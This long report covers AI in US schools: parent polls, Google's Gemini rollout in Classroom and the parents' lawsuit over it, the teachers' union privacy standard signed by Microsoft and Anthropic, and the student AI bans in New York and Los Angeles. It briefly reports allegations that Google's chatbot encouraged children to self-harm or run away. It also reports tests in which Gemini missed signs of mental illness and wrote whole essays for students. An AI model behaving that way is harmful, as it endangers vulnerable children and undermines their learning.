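Parents object most strongly to AI that handles records. In *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools*, Klein (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten parents in a 2025 poll by PDK, an association of educators, did not support schools using AI software to store and analyse grades, test data or other personal information. That figure may include some parents who were unsure.

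Klein mainly discusses a survey by Count on Mothers, a research firm that worked with academics in Chicago and London. The firm questioned 2,290 mothers in October and November 2025. About two-thirds named unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern, and 47% were anxious about the effect on learning and development. The mothers were 30% conservative, 28% liberal and 40% moderate, but the firm did not publish results for each group.

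The Century Foundation (2026), a progressive think tank, commissioned a survey of registered voters, only some of whom were parents, though the survey is sometimes cited alongside these polls.

| Poll | Who answered | What the pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDK, June 2025 | Parents | AI software that stores and analyses students' personal information | Nearly 70% did not support it |
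| Count on Mothers, autumn 2025 | 2,290 mothers with a child under 21 at home | AI in schools generally | About a third open to it with oversight, 20% wanted limits, 6% had few reservations |
| National Parents Union, February 2026 | 1,511 public school parents | Benefits and downsides of AI in schools | 20% saw more benefits, 18% more downsides, 52% about equal |
| National Parents Union, February 2026 | The same parents | Protecting the privacy of student data on education platforms | 65% said more needs to be done |
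| The Century Foundation, May 2026 | 2,002 registered voters | Tech companies collecting and profiting from students' data | 84% concerned |

The Center for Democracy & Technology also surveyed parents, who put privacy first among the topics for teachers' AI training.

### Why the answers differ

A parent can consistently welcome AI lessons and oppose AI record-keeping. A child benefits from a chatbot that explains fractions well, but when software analyses the child's grades, the school or the vendor seems to get most of the benefit while the child bears the risk of a leak. Kaitlyn Regehr, a co-author of the mothers' survey, told Klein that mothers worry about how much schools rely on this technology but also think their children need AI for their careers.

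Differences in wording widen the gap between the two polls' results. The PDK question, as Klein describes it, mentions personal information but no benefits or safeguards. If it had described software that uses test scores to find struggling readers early, more parents would probably have supported it, even though the software would handle the same data. The Count on Mothers result was more favorable partly because the most popular response included oversight and safety standards.

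The National Parents Union poll asked parents about five aspects of data collection, from privacy to giving parents a say, and between 65% and 67% wanted more done on each. The wording made that answer easy to give, because parents chose between "enough is being done" and "more needs to be done", with no mention of cost. The closeness of the results suggests that many parents gave the same general opinion five times. The questions covered all education platforms, not only those with AI. Parents were recruited from online panels and answered in English, so the poll left out many parents of English learners.

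When the Century Foundation offered voters three positions, 49% wanted government rules that keep classroom technology and AI to a minimum, 28% wanted schools to embrace proven tools under government rules, and 23% wanted schools to decide for themselves. The foundation adds the first two figures and reports that 77% want rules. The last two add up to 51% who would let schools use proven tools or decide for themselves. The poll therefore supports regulation much more clearly than it supports keeping AI out.

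Many parents also know little about what schools already do with their children's data. In the mothers' survey, 39% either did not know that technology tools collect their children's data or did not understand how the tracking works, and only one in five said they understood the privacy risks and knew how to protect their child. Schools routinely store grades in software and analyse them, for instance to predict who might drop out. Some parents who rejected this in the PDK poll probably have children at schools that do it.

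### Gemini in software that schools already had

A district that buys a new chatbot has to sign a contract, which gives somebody a reason to ask about data. Google could skip signing a new contract because schools were already using its products. According to the lawsuit, Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's software, are in about 80% of US classrooms. Teachers set and collect work through Google Classroom.

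In August 2026 Google opened a Gemini tab in Classroom to students under 18. Students can use it to turn course materials into flashcards, quizzes and study guides, get help with maths or writing, and generate images (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). The tab appeared only in districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool. Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off.

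Google says it announced the change in June, which gave schools time to prepare. That month, a post on the company's blog, *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026), presented the tools as secure and tailored to teaching. But several administrators learned of the change only after it had happened, and Michael Martin, a high school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, read about it in the news.

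Other companies have been more cautious. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school students, and administrators can enable it only for those aged 13 or over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students. Anthropic bars minors from Claude and limits its classroom product to teachers. Gemini was the only chatbot available to students of all ages through their schools.

Robbie Torney, whose team at Common Sense Media also tested the AI teacher assistants, is among Google's main critics. Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* rates the school version of Gemini "High Risk". Torney's team found that it treated a sixth-grader and a high school senior the same way and missed signs of psychosis and mania. Its Guided Learning mode, which is supposed to coach students through a problem, was easy to leave, and Gemini would then write a whole essay.

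The team gave its worst rating to the AI features in ordinary Google Search, which include AI Overviews, the summaries above the results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in conversation. These features completed all 180 homework assignments in the test. Google called the testing "narrow and ambiguous", according to TNW. The testers used consumer accounts instead of school ones, but Google confirmed that the AI experience is the same for all users.

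Torney also describes a privacy change that got less attention. Google is adding a setting for personalised recommendations that draws on saved activity and location data. It is on by default, even for under-18s with school accounts.

### Who can switch it off

On November 3, 2026, Google changed its policy on AI tools for school students. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, reports that from 2027 the company will turn these tools off unless an administrator turns them on. But schools that keep AI off will also lose Google Search, and their students will see a message that Search is unavailable.

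| Feature | Control in August 2026 | Google's plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini tab in Classroom | Administrators could switch it off | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| Gemini app and Gemini Notebook | Administrators could switch them off | Off until an administrator turns them on |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search | Google offered no switch | Schools can avoid them only by giving up Google Search |

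Administrators control these settings, so a parent who objects has to persuade the district. Torney adds that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop students from talking to it about personal or mental health matters.

Google says it cannot take AI out of Search. This claim is questionable, since Search ran for more than twenty years without AI summaries. Los Angeles Unified disabled AI Mode on students' school devices at the start of the school year and AI Overviews in November. The district has apparently found a way to hide the most visible AI features on devices it manages, though this does not show that Google could offer a version of Search without AI. Students would still see these features on their own phones.

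*Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic who saw a commercial motive but no educational one. Google staff also objected, and the Alphabet Workers Union petitioned executives to let schools disable AI in Search without losing the rest of Search (*Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products*, EconoTimes, 2026).

### The class action

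The law firm McKool Smith, Tech Justice Law, the EdTech Law Center and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent the parents. The case is a class action against Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, meaning that a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The parents ask for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Alternatively, they ask for an order allowing schools and parents to control whether students interact with AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026). They are not seeking money.

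An order to remove Gemini would take it away from schools that want it. Giving schools control would mostly match what Google has promised for 2027, but would also let them keep Search. Giving each parent control would change classrooms most, because a teacher who planned a lesson around Gemini would need a second version for students whose parents had refused.

In Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the lawyers mainly argue that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products and used its monopoly in education to coerce schools into using its AI. The announcement lists privacy among many kinds of harm but does not identify the data involved or the laws Google allegedly broke.

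The parents say students cheat by having Gemini do their assignments for them. They also accuse Google of steering children towards chatbots for help they should get from family or a therapist, of failing to make clear that a chatbot is not a person, and of lacking safeguards against self-harm. The complaint says Google's AI has encouraged children to kill themselves or run away from home. Earlier in 2026, a North Carolina family filed a separate suit, alleging that their daughter had discussed suicidal thoughts with Google's AI for months on a Chromebook.

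No court has tested any of these claims. Torney's results give some independent support to the complaint about homework and the concern about missing safeguards, though a chatbot can fail a test without having harmed a particular child. The weakest evidence is the drop in test scores in Boston, Denver and New York City after schools enabled or promoted Google's AI tools. Scores fall for many reasons, and many students could use other chatbots on their phones. A fair test would compare these districts with similar ones that kept Gemini off.

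The parents' coercion argument has a stronger factual basis, because Google has announced that schools that refuse AI will lose Search. A federal judge also ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. But that case did not concern schools, and Google can point to other search engines, which schools are already considering.

The parents will probably also have to show that Gemini has injured their children or is about to. Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by users who said Google had turned on Gemini in three of its services without their consent. The judge found that they had not shown an injury but let them amend their complaint. A Texas court need not follow that ruling. Google could also argue that a product turned off by default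 no longer threatens anyone, at least outside Search.

Google says that it builds its tools to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools control them. It has promised to review the claims. On the day of the filing, dozens of lawmakers asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate Google's conduct in schools. An FTC official told senators that the agency took the issue very seriously but would not say whether it had opened an investigation.

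### Whose consent counts

Google has long relied on schools to consent for parents, and it defended this practice in two earlier cases. In 2020 New Mexico's attorney general accused the company of using Chromebooks to collect children's browsing, searches and passwords. COPPA lets schools consent in parents' place when the data serves an educational purpose. According to MediaPost's *Google Defeats New Mexico AG's Lawsuit Over Student's Privacy*, Google argued that schools know who the parents are and are in regular contact with them. Judge Nancy Freudenthal agreed that the law requires only "any reasonable effort" to reach parents, and dismissed the claims.

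Freudenthal also considered data that a company collects for its own commercial purposes as well as for the school. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judge found it persuasive that schools could obtain consent for this "as an intermediary", which seems to mean collecting consent from parents and passing it on. Under the ruling, Google therefore needs parents' agreement for commercial uses, even if the school asks for it. Claims Journal's *US Judge Dismisses New Mexico Privacy Claims Against Google* (2020) notes that the court gave weight to the permission forms that many schools send home at the start of the year. A form about internet access, however, would not tell a parent much about a chatbot.

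In April 2025 a group of parents filed another class action, *Schwarz v. Google*, in federal court in California. Law360 (2025) lists the judge as Richard Seeborg. The parents allege that Google used trackers in Chromebooks and its school software to collect data on tens of millions of children. They also say that when students log in on a family device, Google can mistake a relative's activity for the child's and build a false profile (Government Technology, 2025).

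Google replied that the schools had consented and that COPPA overrides the parents' state-law claims (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025)). The parents answered that Google was using a law meant to protect children's privacy as permission to take their data (MLex's *Google can't rely on schools to get consent to collect student data* (2025)). Parents cannot sue under COPPA itself, so the dispute over state law could decide whether they have a case.

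How COPPA applies to the Gemini tab depends on the student's age and the feature. For a ten-year-old making flashcards, the school's consent is probably enough, because the purpose is educational. It is less clear that a school could consent to recommendations based on a child's location. COPPA does not cover students aged 13 and over, so for most high school students, no federal rule required Google to get parental consent before the tab appeared.

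The timing could matter more than the purpose. COPPA's regulations require new consent when a company materially changes what data it collects or how it uses that data. Google can point out that the tab went only to districts that already allowed students to use Gemini. The parents could reply that a school that approved a separate app did not agree to put a chatbot beside every assignment. Google's position should be stronger from 2027, when an administrator will have to turn Gemini on.

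Because Google ties Search to AI, the parents could also argue under COPPA's limit on unnecessary data that looking up a simple fact, such as the capital of Peru, doesn't require a chatbot to record the user's questions. But they would have to show that AI in Search collects more data than ordinary Search does.

FERPA would help the parents even less, because it gives them no right to sue. It does require the school to have direct control over how the vendor uses records, and a school that discovers a new feature only after it has gone live can't easily claim to have that control. But being able to switch the feature off is also a form of control, and FERPA was not written for software that changes after a school approves it.

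Both laws let the school decide in place of the family, but only 16% of the parents in the National Parents Union poll wanted to leave these decisions to the school. Google could win the argument about consent even though most families still want a say.

### Do parents' objections reach teachers?

There is little evidence that parents' objections change what individual teachers feel free to do with AI. Researchers have asked teachers about their own worries and about guidance from administrators, but apparently not whether a parent's complaint ever made them drop a tool. At Martin's school in Ohio, Gemini was turned off because teachers "as a whole haven't been trained to use it", and Martin did not mention parents. The restriction was not complete, since a social studies teacher there was showing students the Gemini app in late August.

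Some teachers may avoid uploading essays because they expect complaints, and the polls suggest that this expectation is reasonable. Others may feel pressure to use AI. In the Century Foundation's poll, 81% of voters worried that schools were pressing teachers to use unproven technology, although this measures voters' fears and not teachers' experience.

Parents have had a more visible influence on districts. In Los Angeles, parents and privacy advocates demanded closer scrutiny of technology contracts after the chatbot Ed failed. In New York City, a coalition that included parents petitioned the mayor for a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms. Both cities' school systems have since barred students from using generative AI for a year, though this does not prove that parents caused the bans. Los Angeles let staff keep the Google features it disabled for students, so teachers can still use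 them to plan lessons but cannot ask the class to use them.

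## The teachers' union standard for AI contracts

The parents suing Google want a court to give schools and families more control over AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members, is trying to win some of that control through contracts. Microsoft signed the union's safety and privacy standard for schools in September 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, signed it in November. Both companies also help pay for the union's AI training.

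### From training academy to binding contract

In 2024 the AFT published nine principles for using technology in schools, which were not binding on companies. In July 2025 the AFT and its local affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre in New York City. Sparks describes the academy as a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to K-12 Dive, it aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030. That is less than $60 per teacher. OpenAI also supplies priority access to its technology and credits for building classroom tools.

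Less than a year later, in May 2026, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, on nearly all screens before third grade, and on companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, for students under 16. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, reported Weingarten's view that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum. But they had been slower to accept its privacy and safety terms, because they would have to change their products.

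Microsoft signed on September 7, and the union announced the deal two days later. Anthropic's agreement took effect on November 10, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

### What the companies agreed to

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a ten-principle contract between the academy and each company. Its definition of student data includes prompts, the software's answers and any memory files a chatbot keeps about a student. It is unclear whether FERPA covers any of these. Most of the protections also cover what teachers type. Anthropic's signed copy has the same definitions, exclusions, training ban and two-year term as Microsoft's.

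The strongest term bans a company from training or improving an AI model with anything students or teachers enter, even after removing names. The ban covers data the company collected before signing, extends to its subcontractors and continues after the contract ends. If the academy asks, a senior officer of the company must confirm in writing each year that it has complied.

The ban has one exception, for safety and security. If a student tells a chatbot about self-harm, the company may use the message to improve software that detects such messages, but not to improve the chatbot in general. It must use as little data as it reasonably can and keep records showing that it stayed within the exception. A detector has to be trained on examples, so some exception is probably necessary. But this exception covers the writing that students would least want a company to keep, and it lets the company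 keep that writing past the normal deletion deadline.

Companies may collect only the data a product strictly needs. They need a school's written approval to track students' precise location, log keystrokes, build long-term profiles or collect biometric data such as voiceprints and eye movements. A district could therefore allow keystroke logging to help settle disputes about AI-written essays. Microsoft also obtained an exemption for Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practise public speaking.

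When a school deletes data, the company has up to 180 days to remove it from active systems. It may also take up to 180 days to remove it from backups, and the contract does not make clear whether the two periods overlap. If they run one after the other, an essay that a school deletes in September could still exist the following August. In *Claude for Teachers*, Anthropic promises to delete data within 30 days after a district leaves, unless the law requires the company to keep it. The standard does not cancel better terms like this one.

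The standard's security terms would have helped at PowerSchool. They require companies to use multi-factor authentication for all staff who can reach school data, and to hold subcontractors to the same rules. Companies must also keep access logs for at least 180 days, so when PowerSchool discovered the theft in December 2024, its logs would still have covered the unexplained login that August.

Companies must report a breach within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting one, so they cannot argue, as PowerSchool did, that the deadline started later.

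The fairness terms are weaker. Companies must regularly test their products on different groups of students, but the sentence requiring this is garbled, and it is unclear whether schools would see the results. A company may supply a tool that performs materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners if it discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it. Banning such tools outright might discourage companies from looking for bias, but disclosure helps only if a district reads it and acts on it.

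Within a year, each company must also fund a peer-reviewed study of how its school products perform for different groups. The academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, and the company cannot edit or delay their findings. The researchers can use public or artificial data, which suits audits that change only the name or label on an essay. Measuring how often teachers correct biased marks would require a separately authorised study in real classrooms.

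The academy, for its part, will teach educators not to use AI for:

- grading without human review
- disciplinary decisions or recommendations based on AI analysis of behaviour
- placement, such as ability grouping or special education referrals
- emotional or psychological assessment of students or staff
- surveillance to predict how students or staff will behave

These rules apply only to the academy's courses, so the software may still do all five. The discipline rule would probably bar asking a chatbot for a behaviour intervention plan, the task in which Common Sense Media found a racial pattern. The list does not mention disability support plans, although many special education teachers already use AI for them. The grading rule depends on human review, which is a poor safeguard against a bias of a point or two.

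### Where the protections stop

The standard covers only generative AI that companies design and market mainly for education and that schools use under an agreement with the company. It excludes general-purpose office, communication and search products, even if a school licenses them. The training ban may therefore not cover an essay that a teacher pastes into an ordinary office assistant. The boundary is unclear for Microsoft, which lists the security certificates of Microsoft 365, its general office suite, as evidence for its education products.

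Much of the software that has harmed students falls outside the standard. Gaggle and AI-writing detectors mostly classify text instead of generating it, and PowerSchool's student information system is a database.

Companies may also keep what the standard calls telemetry, meaning technical records of how people use a product, once they have removed identifying details. They can use these records to improve products, but not to train generative models, advertise or profile users. Telemetry is also exempt from the wider ban on improving "any AI model", so on a literal reading a company could use it to train a non-generative model, such as one that predicts which features schools will use.

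Telemetry without names can still identify a student, partly because a company may keep the school's or district's identity attached for some purposes. Suppose a district has 400 ninth-graders, of whom 1% use a screen reader and 5% speak Vietnamese at home. A record that a ninth-grader used a screen reader would fit about four students. If the record also showed that the software was set to Vietnamese, it would probably fit only one.

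Data that someone could reasonably link to a student does not count as telemetry, so keeping it as telemetry would breach the contract. But the company first decides what is linkable, and more data becomes linkable as AI gets better at matching background facts. Anthropic promises in its own school data agreement not to try to re-identify de-identified data. The standard has no such explicit promise, though its ban on profiling rules out many of the reasons a company might try. Usage records also reveal much less than essays do, so the standard's exclusion of general-purpose products is probably a bigger gap than its treatment of telemetry.

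A district also has to act before it can rely on the standard. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, states that from November 1, 2026 districts can add the terms to new or existing agreements without renegotiating them. In *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*, Gioino (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would take effect that day whether or not a district did anything. The contract does not support this, because its principles apply to customers who have "opted in". A district that relied on Smith's remark might have no claim under the standard after a breach.

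*Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026), which relies on the union's announcement, reports that Anthropic's terms apply automatically to existing district agreements for Claude for Teachers. But the contract Anthropic signed has the same opt-in wording as Microsoft's, so a careful district would still ask for written confirmation that the terms apply.

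The right to enforce the standard depends on the term:

| Duty | Who can enforce it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban, deletion, security and breach notice | A district that has added the terms, and the academy | The district can cancel and seek damages; the academy can expel the company from the standard |
| Plain-language guides for families | The academy | Notice, discussion and time to fix the problem |
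| Independent equity study | The academy and the AFT | Notice, discussion and time to fix the problem |

Families have no explicit right to enforce any of these duties. The seventh principle, "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", gives parents information and a way to ask questions, but no new right to refuse. The academy cannot expel a company for an unfinished repair while the company is working on it diligently.

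The contract lasts two years unless both sides renew it in writing, and a company can leave with 60 days' notice. Microsoft does not expect to have one of the required certificates, for managing AI systems, until December 2027, about two-thirds of the way through its term. The bans on training AI on data and on selling data are permanent, and a company that leaves must still honour any terms a district has put into its own contract.

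The contract is inconsistent about reporting breaches that happen after a school leaves. The ninth principle requires the company to report them for as long as it holds the data, but the tenth ends that duty after two years at the latest. Only the ninth would have covered the Alberta school division that left PowerSchool in 2021 and found in January 2025 that the company still had its records.

### Claude for Teachers and student records

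Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a free version of its chatbot for American school staff, in July 2026, before it signed the standard. Langreo (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, reported that the launch material described uploading class rosters, test data and attendance to plan lessons. Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* described the privacy terms as "written to comply with FERPA" and told districts they had nothing to set up.

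Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Langreo that a company cannot declare itself FERPA-compliant, because the law applies to school districts. The district has to decide which exception allows it to share records, and teachers can very rarely consent to this. Mark Racine, a former technology leader in Boston's public schools, criticised Anthropic for skipping district leaders. TCEA, an association for educators who work with technology, reported that some districts were considering blocking the tool until they had reviewed it.

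On August 28 Anthropic released a version that districts can manage and corrected its launch post. Anthropic now states in the post that using identifiable student information requires authorisation from the school or district, and the post's examples use de-identified data. Under the current terms, teachers on individual accounts may not enter identifiable student information without that authorisation.

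Suppose the teacher of the ninth-grader who wrote about a family quarrel in Maine deletes the student's name and uploads the essay to an individual account. Anthropic will not train on the essay, its terms include FERPA-style protections, and it has signed the union's standard. But the district has not authorised the upload, and the story still identifies the student to anyone who knows the family. The teacher has broken Anthropic's terms, and the district may have broken FERPA. The standard probably does not cover the upload, because the teacher accepted the terms individually and the school has no agreement with Anthropic.

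The district version solves the authorisation problem but gives the employer more access to the teacher's work. The district's main account holder can turn on a tool to read or delete any member's chats and files. The union's standard does not prevent this. It gives the district and its students ownership of every prompt, including those a teacher writes. A teacher who asks Claude how to word a complaint about a principal should therefore assume that the district could read the chat.

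Teachers would have to win limits on that kind of reading in their labour contracts. Weingarten said in May that AI would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year, and the AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, had recently added language on AI to its contract.

### Where OpenAI and Google stand

In September Weingarten said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they were willing to sign the standard. The union's November announcement mentioned OpenAI only as a partner in the academy, so the standard does not yet cover one of the largest suppliers. OpenAI works with more than 100 school organisations and reaches over 300,000 educators and staff. It has a separate privacy agreement across 16 states that gives districts a common way to check ChatGPT for Teachers against their own requirements.

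Google is not a partner in the academy, and there is no public sign that it is negotiating with the union. Even if Google signed, the parents suing it would probably gain little. The standard requires notice of new features and a way to switch them off, and Google can argue that it provided both for the Gemini tab in Classroom. Schools cannot switch off the AI in Google Search, but the standard excludes search products. But if Google signed, it would have to fund an independent equity study of its education tools.

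### The critics and the union's replies

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the limits on data collection, training and advertising. But its executive director, Josh Golin, argued in *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026) that the deal avoids the most important question, whether students should use AI products in school at all. Fairplay wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. Golin also thinks schools are unable to enforce such a contract, and would prefer industry-wide rules that state attorneys general and families could enforce in court.

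The union agrees with much of this. Weingarten wants the standard written into law and supports the limits on student AI in New York and Los Angeles. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, wants trained teachers to examine AI products before New York considers lifting its ban. They favor signing now because, they say, federal and state governments have done almost nothing.

The two sides differ mainly on whether the contract makes a law less likely. Golin fears that it will "hoodwink policymakers" into thinking they don't need to act. It could also make a law more likely, because companies that have accepted the terms would lose less from a law that imposes the same terms on competitors.

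The PowerSchool breach supports Golin's point about enforcement, since many of the affected schools relied on written promises without checking them. The standard improves on this by requiring certificates, independent security tests and audit reports. But companies must send most of these to the academy, so a lot depends on whether the academy, which is a training centre, has the staff to examine them.

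Other critics object that the union negotiated with its own funders. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) makes this objection from the left. Cherkin and Champney's *An Uncomfortable Union* had already criticised the academy's partnership with OpenAI, arguing that nobody can use AI ethically because companies built the models on plagiarised work. Fortune (2025) more neutrally described an exchange in which the union gets millions of dollars for training and the companies get a chance to make inroads into schools. Weingarten replied that "there is no one else who is helping us with this".

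The union has opposed its funders' interests despite the funding. For example, a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools would deprive Microsoft and OpenAI of potential users. But some of the exclusions are convenient for the companies that signed, especially the one for general-purpose products. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the union resisted them, so the money could have influenced the text without leaving any evidence.

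EFI's *AFT and Microsoft Reach AI Privacy Agreement for Schools*, from a group that promotes school choice and opposes union influence, warns that the deal may shape privacy policy in public schools and so affect parents' oversight. Mulgrew argues that the agreement provides protections families have been demanding. But parents are not a party to it, and the union's interests can differ from theirs. For example, each company must defend the academy and the AFT against claims that a district or user brings over the company's products. This is an ordinary precaution for an organisation that lends its name to a product, but families who might bring such claims have no right to sue under the contract.

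### No district named, and no evidence on willingness

The union and Microsoft have not named a district that has added the terms to its contract. AFT (2026) says the Anthropic agreement makes the standards enforceable in thousands of schools. That figure is apparently based on automatic coverage, so it does not show how many districts have chosen the standard or know that it applies to them.

Nobody appears to have tested whether the standard makes teachers more willing to use AI. It might help in the situation Mulgrew describes, where a parent asks what is happening to their child's data and the teacher cannot give an assurance. A teacher in that position might well avoid the tool. But in the studies of adoption, worry about privacy had little effect on willingness or use, so the standard's direct effect on teachers is probably small. The standard may matter more to districts, because an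 administrator who would have blocked a tool may approve it once the contract has acceptable terms.

Anthropic is evaluating Claude for Teachers in Detroit's public schools this autumn to study teachers' wellbeing and practice (Anthropic, *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, 2026). The evaluation may show how teachers use the tool, but it is unlikely to isolate the effect of the privacy terms, because Anthropic applies them to every existing district agreement at once. Microsoft's opt-in system allows a better comparison because districts will add the terms at different times. Researchers could check whether teachers' use rises more after a district adds them than it does in districts that have not yet added them. The districts would have to supply the usage records, because the standard bars companies from using identifiable school data for research.

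## New York and Los Angeles bar student use of generative AI

The union's standard restricts what companies may do with data when students use their AI. The two largest US school systems went further on September 2, 2026, a week before the union announced that Microsoft had signed the standard. They barred most students from using generative AI in school for the year. New York City's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles's covers every grade. Teachers in both cities may still use AI.

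### What New York stopped

New York's ban starts with 2-K, a programme for two-year-olds, and covers about two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It applies only to generative AI that students use themselves, so it doesn't cover software that just sorts or scores. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade.

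High school students may use AI in a few settings. All must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, including its biases and its use of data. Students in career courses such as computer science may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision. Up to 50,000 others can join one of five pilots, in no more than five classes per school. That is at most one in six of the roughly 300,000 students above eighth grade.

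| Pilot | What students do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Analyse texts and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Work through maths problems with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos that the teacher chooses | 10–20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI answers for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
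| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI projects for problems in their community | One class period a week |

Officials chose the five partly because they had passed the school system's privacy and security review. A product that passes can still have many companies handling its data, and Brisk lists 22 outside firms that do.

The main exceptions are for students with disabilities and students learning English. A student with severe cerebral palsy can still type with eye-tracking software, for example, and schools can still use a translation app called "Hello!" to talk to families.

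The city also withdrew about 38 products that schools had been using, or switched off the AI in them. A mayoral adviser explained in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) that the city had to withdraw any product whose AI could not be switched off. Officials have promised to review every technology tool in the schools and bar any that is not "mission-critical to learning".

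The rules for teachers, including the ban on AI grading, did not change. With caution, teachers may also use AI to write to parents or analyse student data, as Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

### How Los Angeles differs

Los Angeles school board members were surprised to learn of the district's moratorium at the first meeting of their AI committee, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of a unanimous June vote to limit screen time. Board member Kelly Gonez had assumed the previous year's policy still applied. Under that policy, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools after taking a course in digital citizenship, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive.

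Software now blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets the Los Angeles district gives students, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). The district's ban is therefore broader than New York's, and simpler because it has no high school pilots. The ban does not cover students' own devices, for which the district had no policy in September, but officials told the board that they can track AI use on a personal device if the student is logged in to a school account.

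### The campaign for a pause

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, but by August 2023 both were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Los Angeles launched the chatbot Ed in spring 2024.

In New York, the push for a longer pause began with parents. In *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, Leonie Haimson asked the newly elected mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to stop new AI contracts and suspend products that students use or that mine their data. Thousands of parents and teachers signed it. Haimson runs Class Size Matters, which has long campaigned for stricter school privacy rules. In April 2026 Fairplay, which later criticised the union's contract, called for a five-year national pause with the support of more than 200 organisations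 and experts.

The school system, by contrast, had published draft guidance encouraging teachers to use AI for lessons and communication, and planned to finish it in June, News 12 reported.

Then, in May, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the education department protects student data. The audit covered 2020 to 2025. Route Fifty's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) sets out the main findings:

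- Auditors counted 141 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025 in which data leaked from the department or its vendors.
- The department had no complete inventory of the software its schools used. After the PowerSchool breach, staff had to contact schools individually to learn that four had been affected.
- Of 528 schools that answered a survey, 218 used record systems other than the two central ones, at least 70 different applications in all.
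- Nearly 43,000 employees, about a quarter of the staff, had not completed the annual privacy training that state rules require.

Officials reported 48% of the incidents to the state late, and about 11% of notices to families were late. The delays ranged from one to 460 days, according to Government Technology. The auditors found no direct violation of FERPA.

The department agreed to start tracking the software each school uses but denied that it lacked central oversight, noting that it vets vendors centrally. The auditors replied that vetting was not the problem, since a central office can approve a product and still not know which schools hold student data in it.

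A majority of the City Council, 29 members, asked for an immediate pause on June 9. Their letter, published as Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), relied on the audit, Fairplay's call and a report in which the Brookings Institution concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education outweigh its benefits. The members wrote that the department's privacy failings had "led to more than 100 student data breaches". This overstates the audit's findings, because its count includes accidental releases and thefts from vendors, and better training in New York would not have protected PowerSchool's support portal. The large breaches that Route Fifty describes involved grading and records systems, not generative AI.

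Fortune (2026) reports that parents, teachers and artists rallied at City Hall over the summer for a two-year pause. Mamdani settled on one year and said the city would extend or amend the policy based on its results.

### Privacy or learning?

New York officials justified the ban mostly on the grounds of learning. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that struggling with hard problems "is learning", and New York City Public Schools justifies the ban up to eighth grade by saying that young children need human interaction and hands-on work. Mamdani also promised that technology companies would not mine children's data, but he spent much more of his speech on how children learn.

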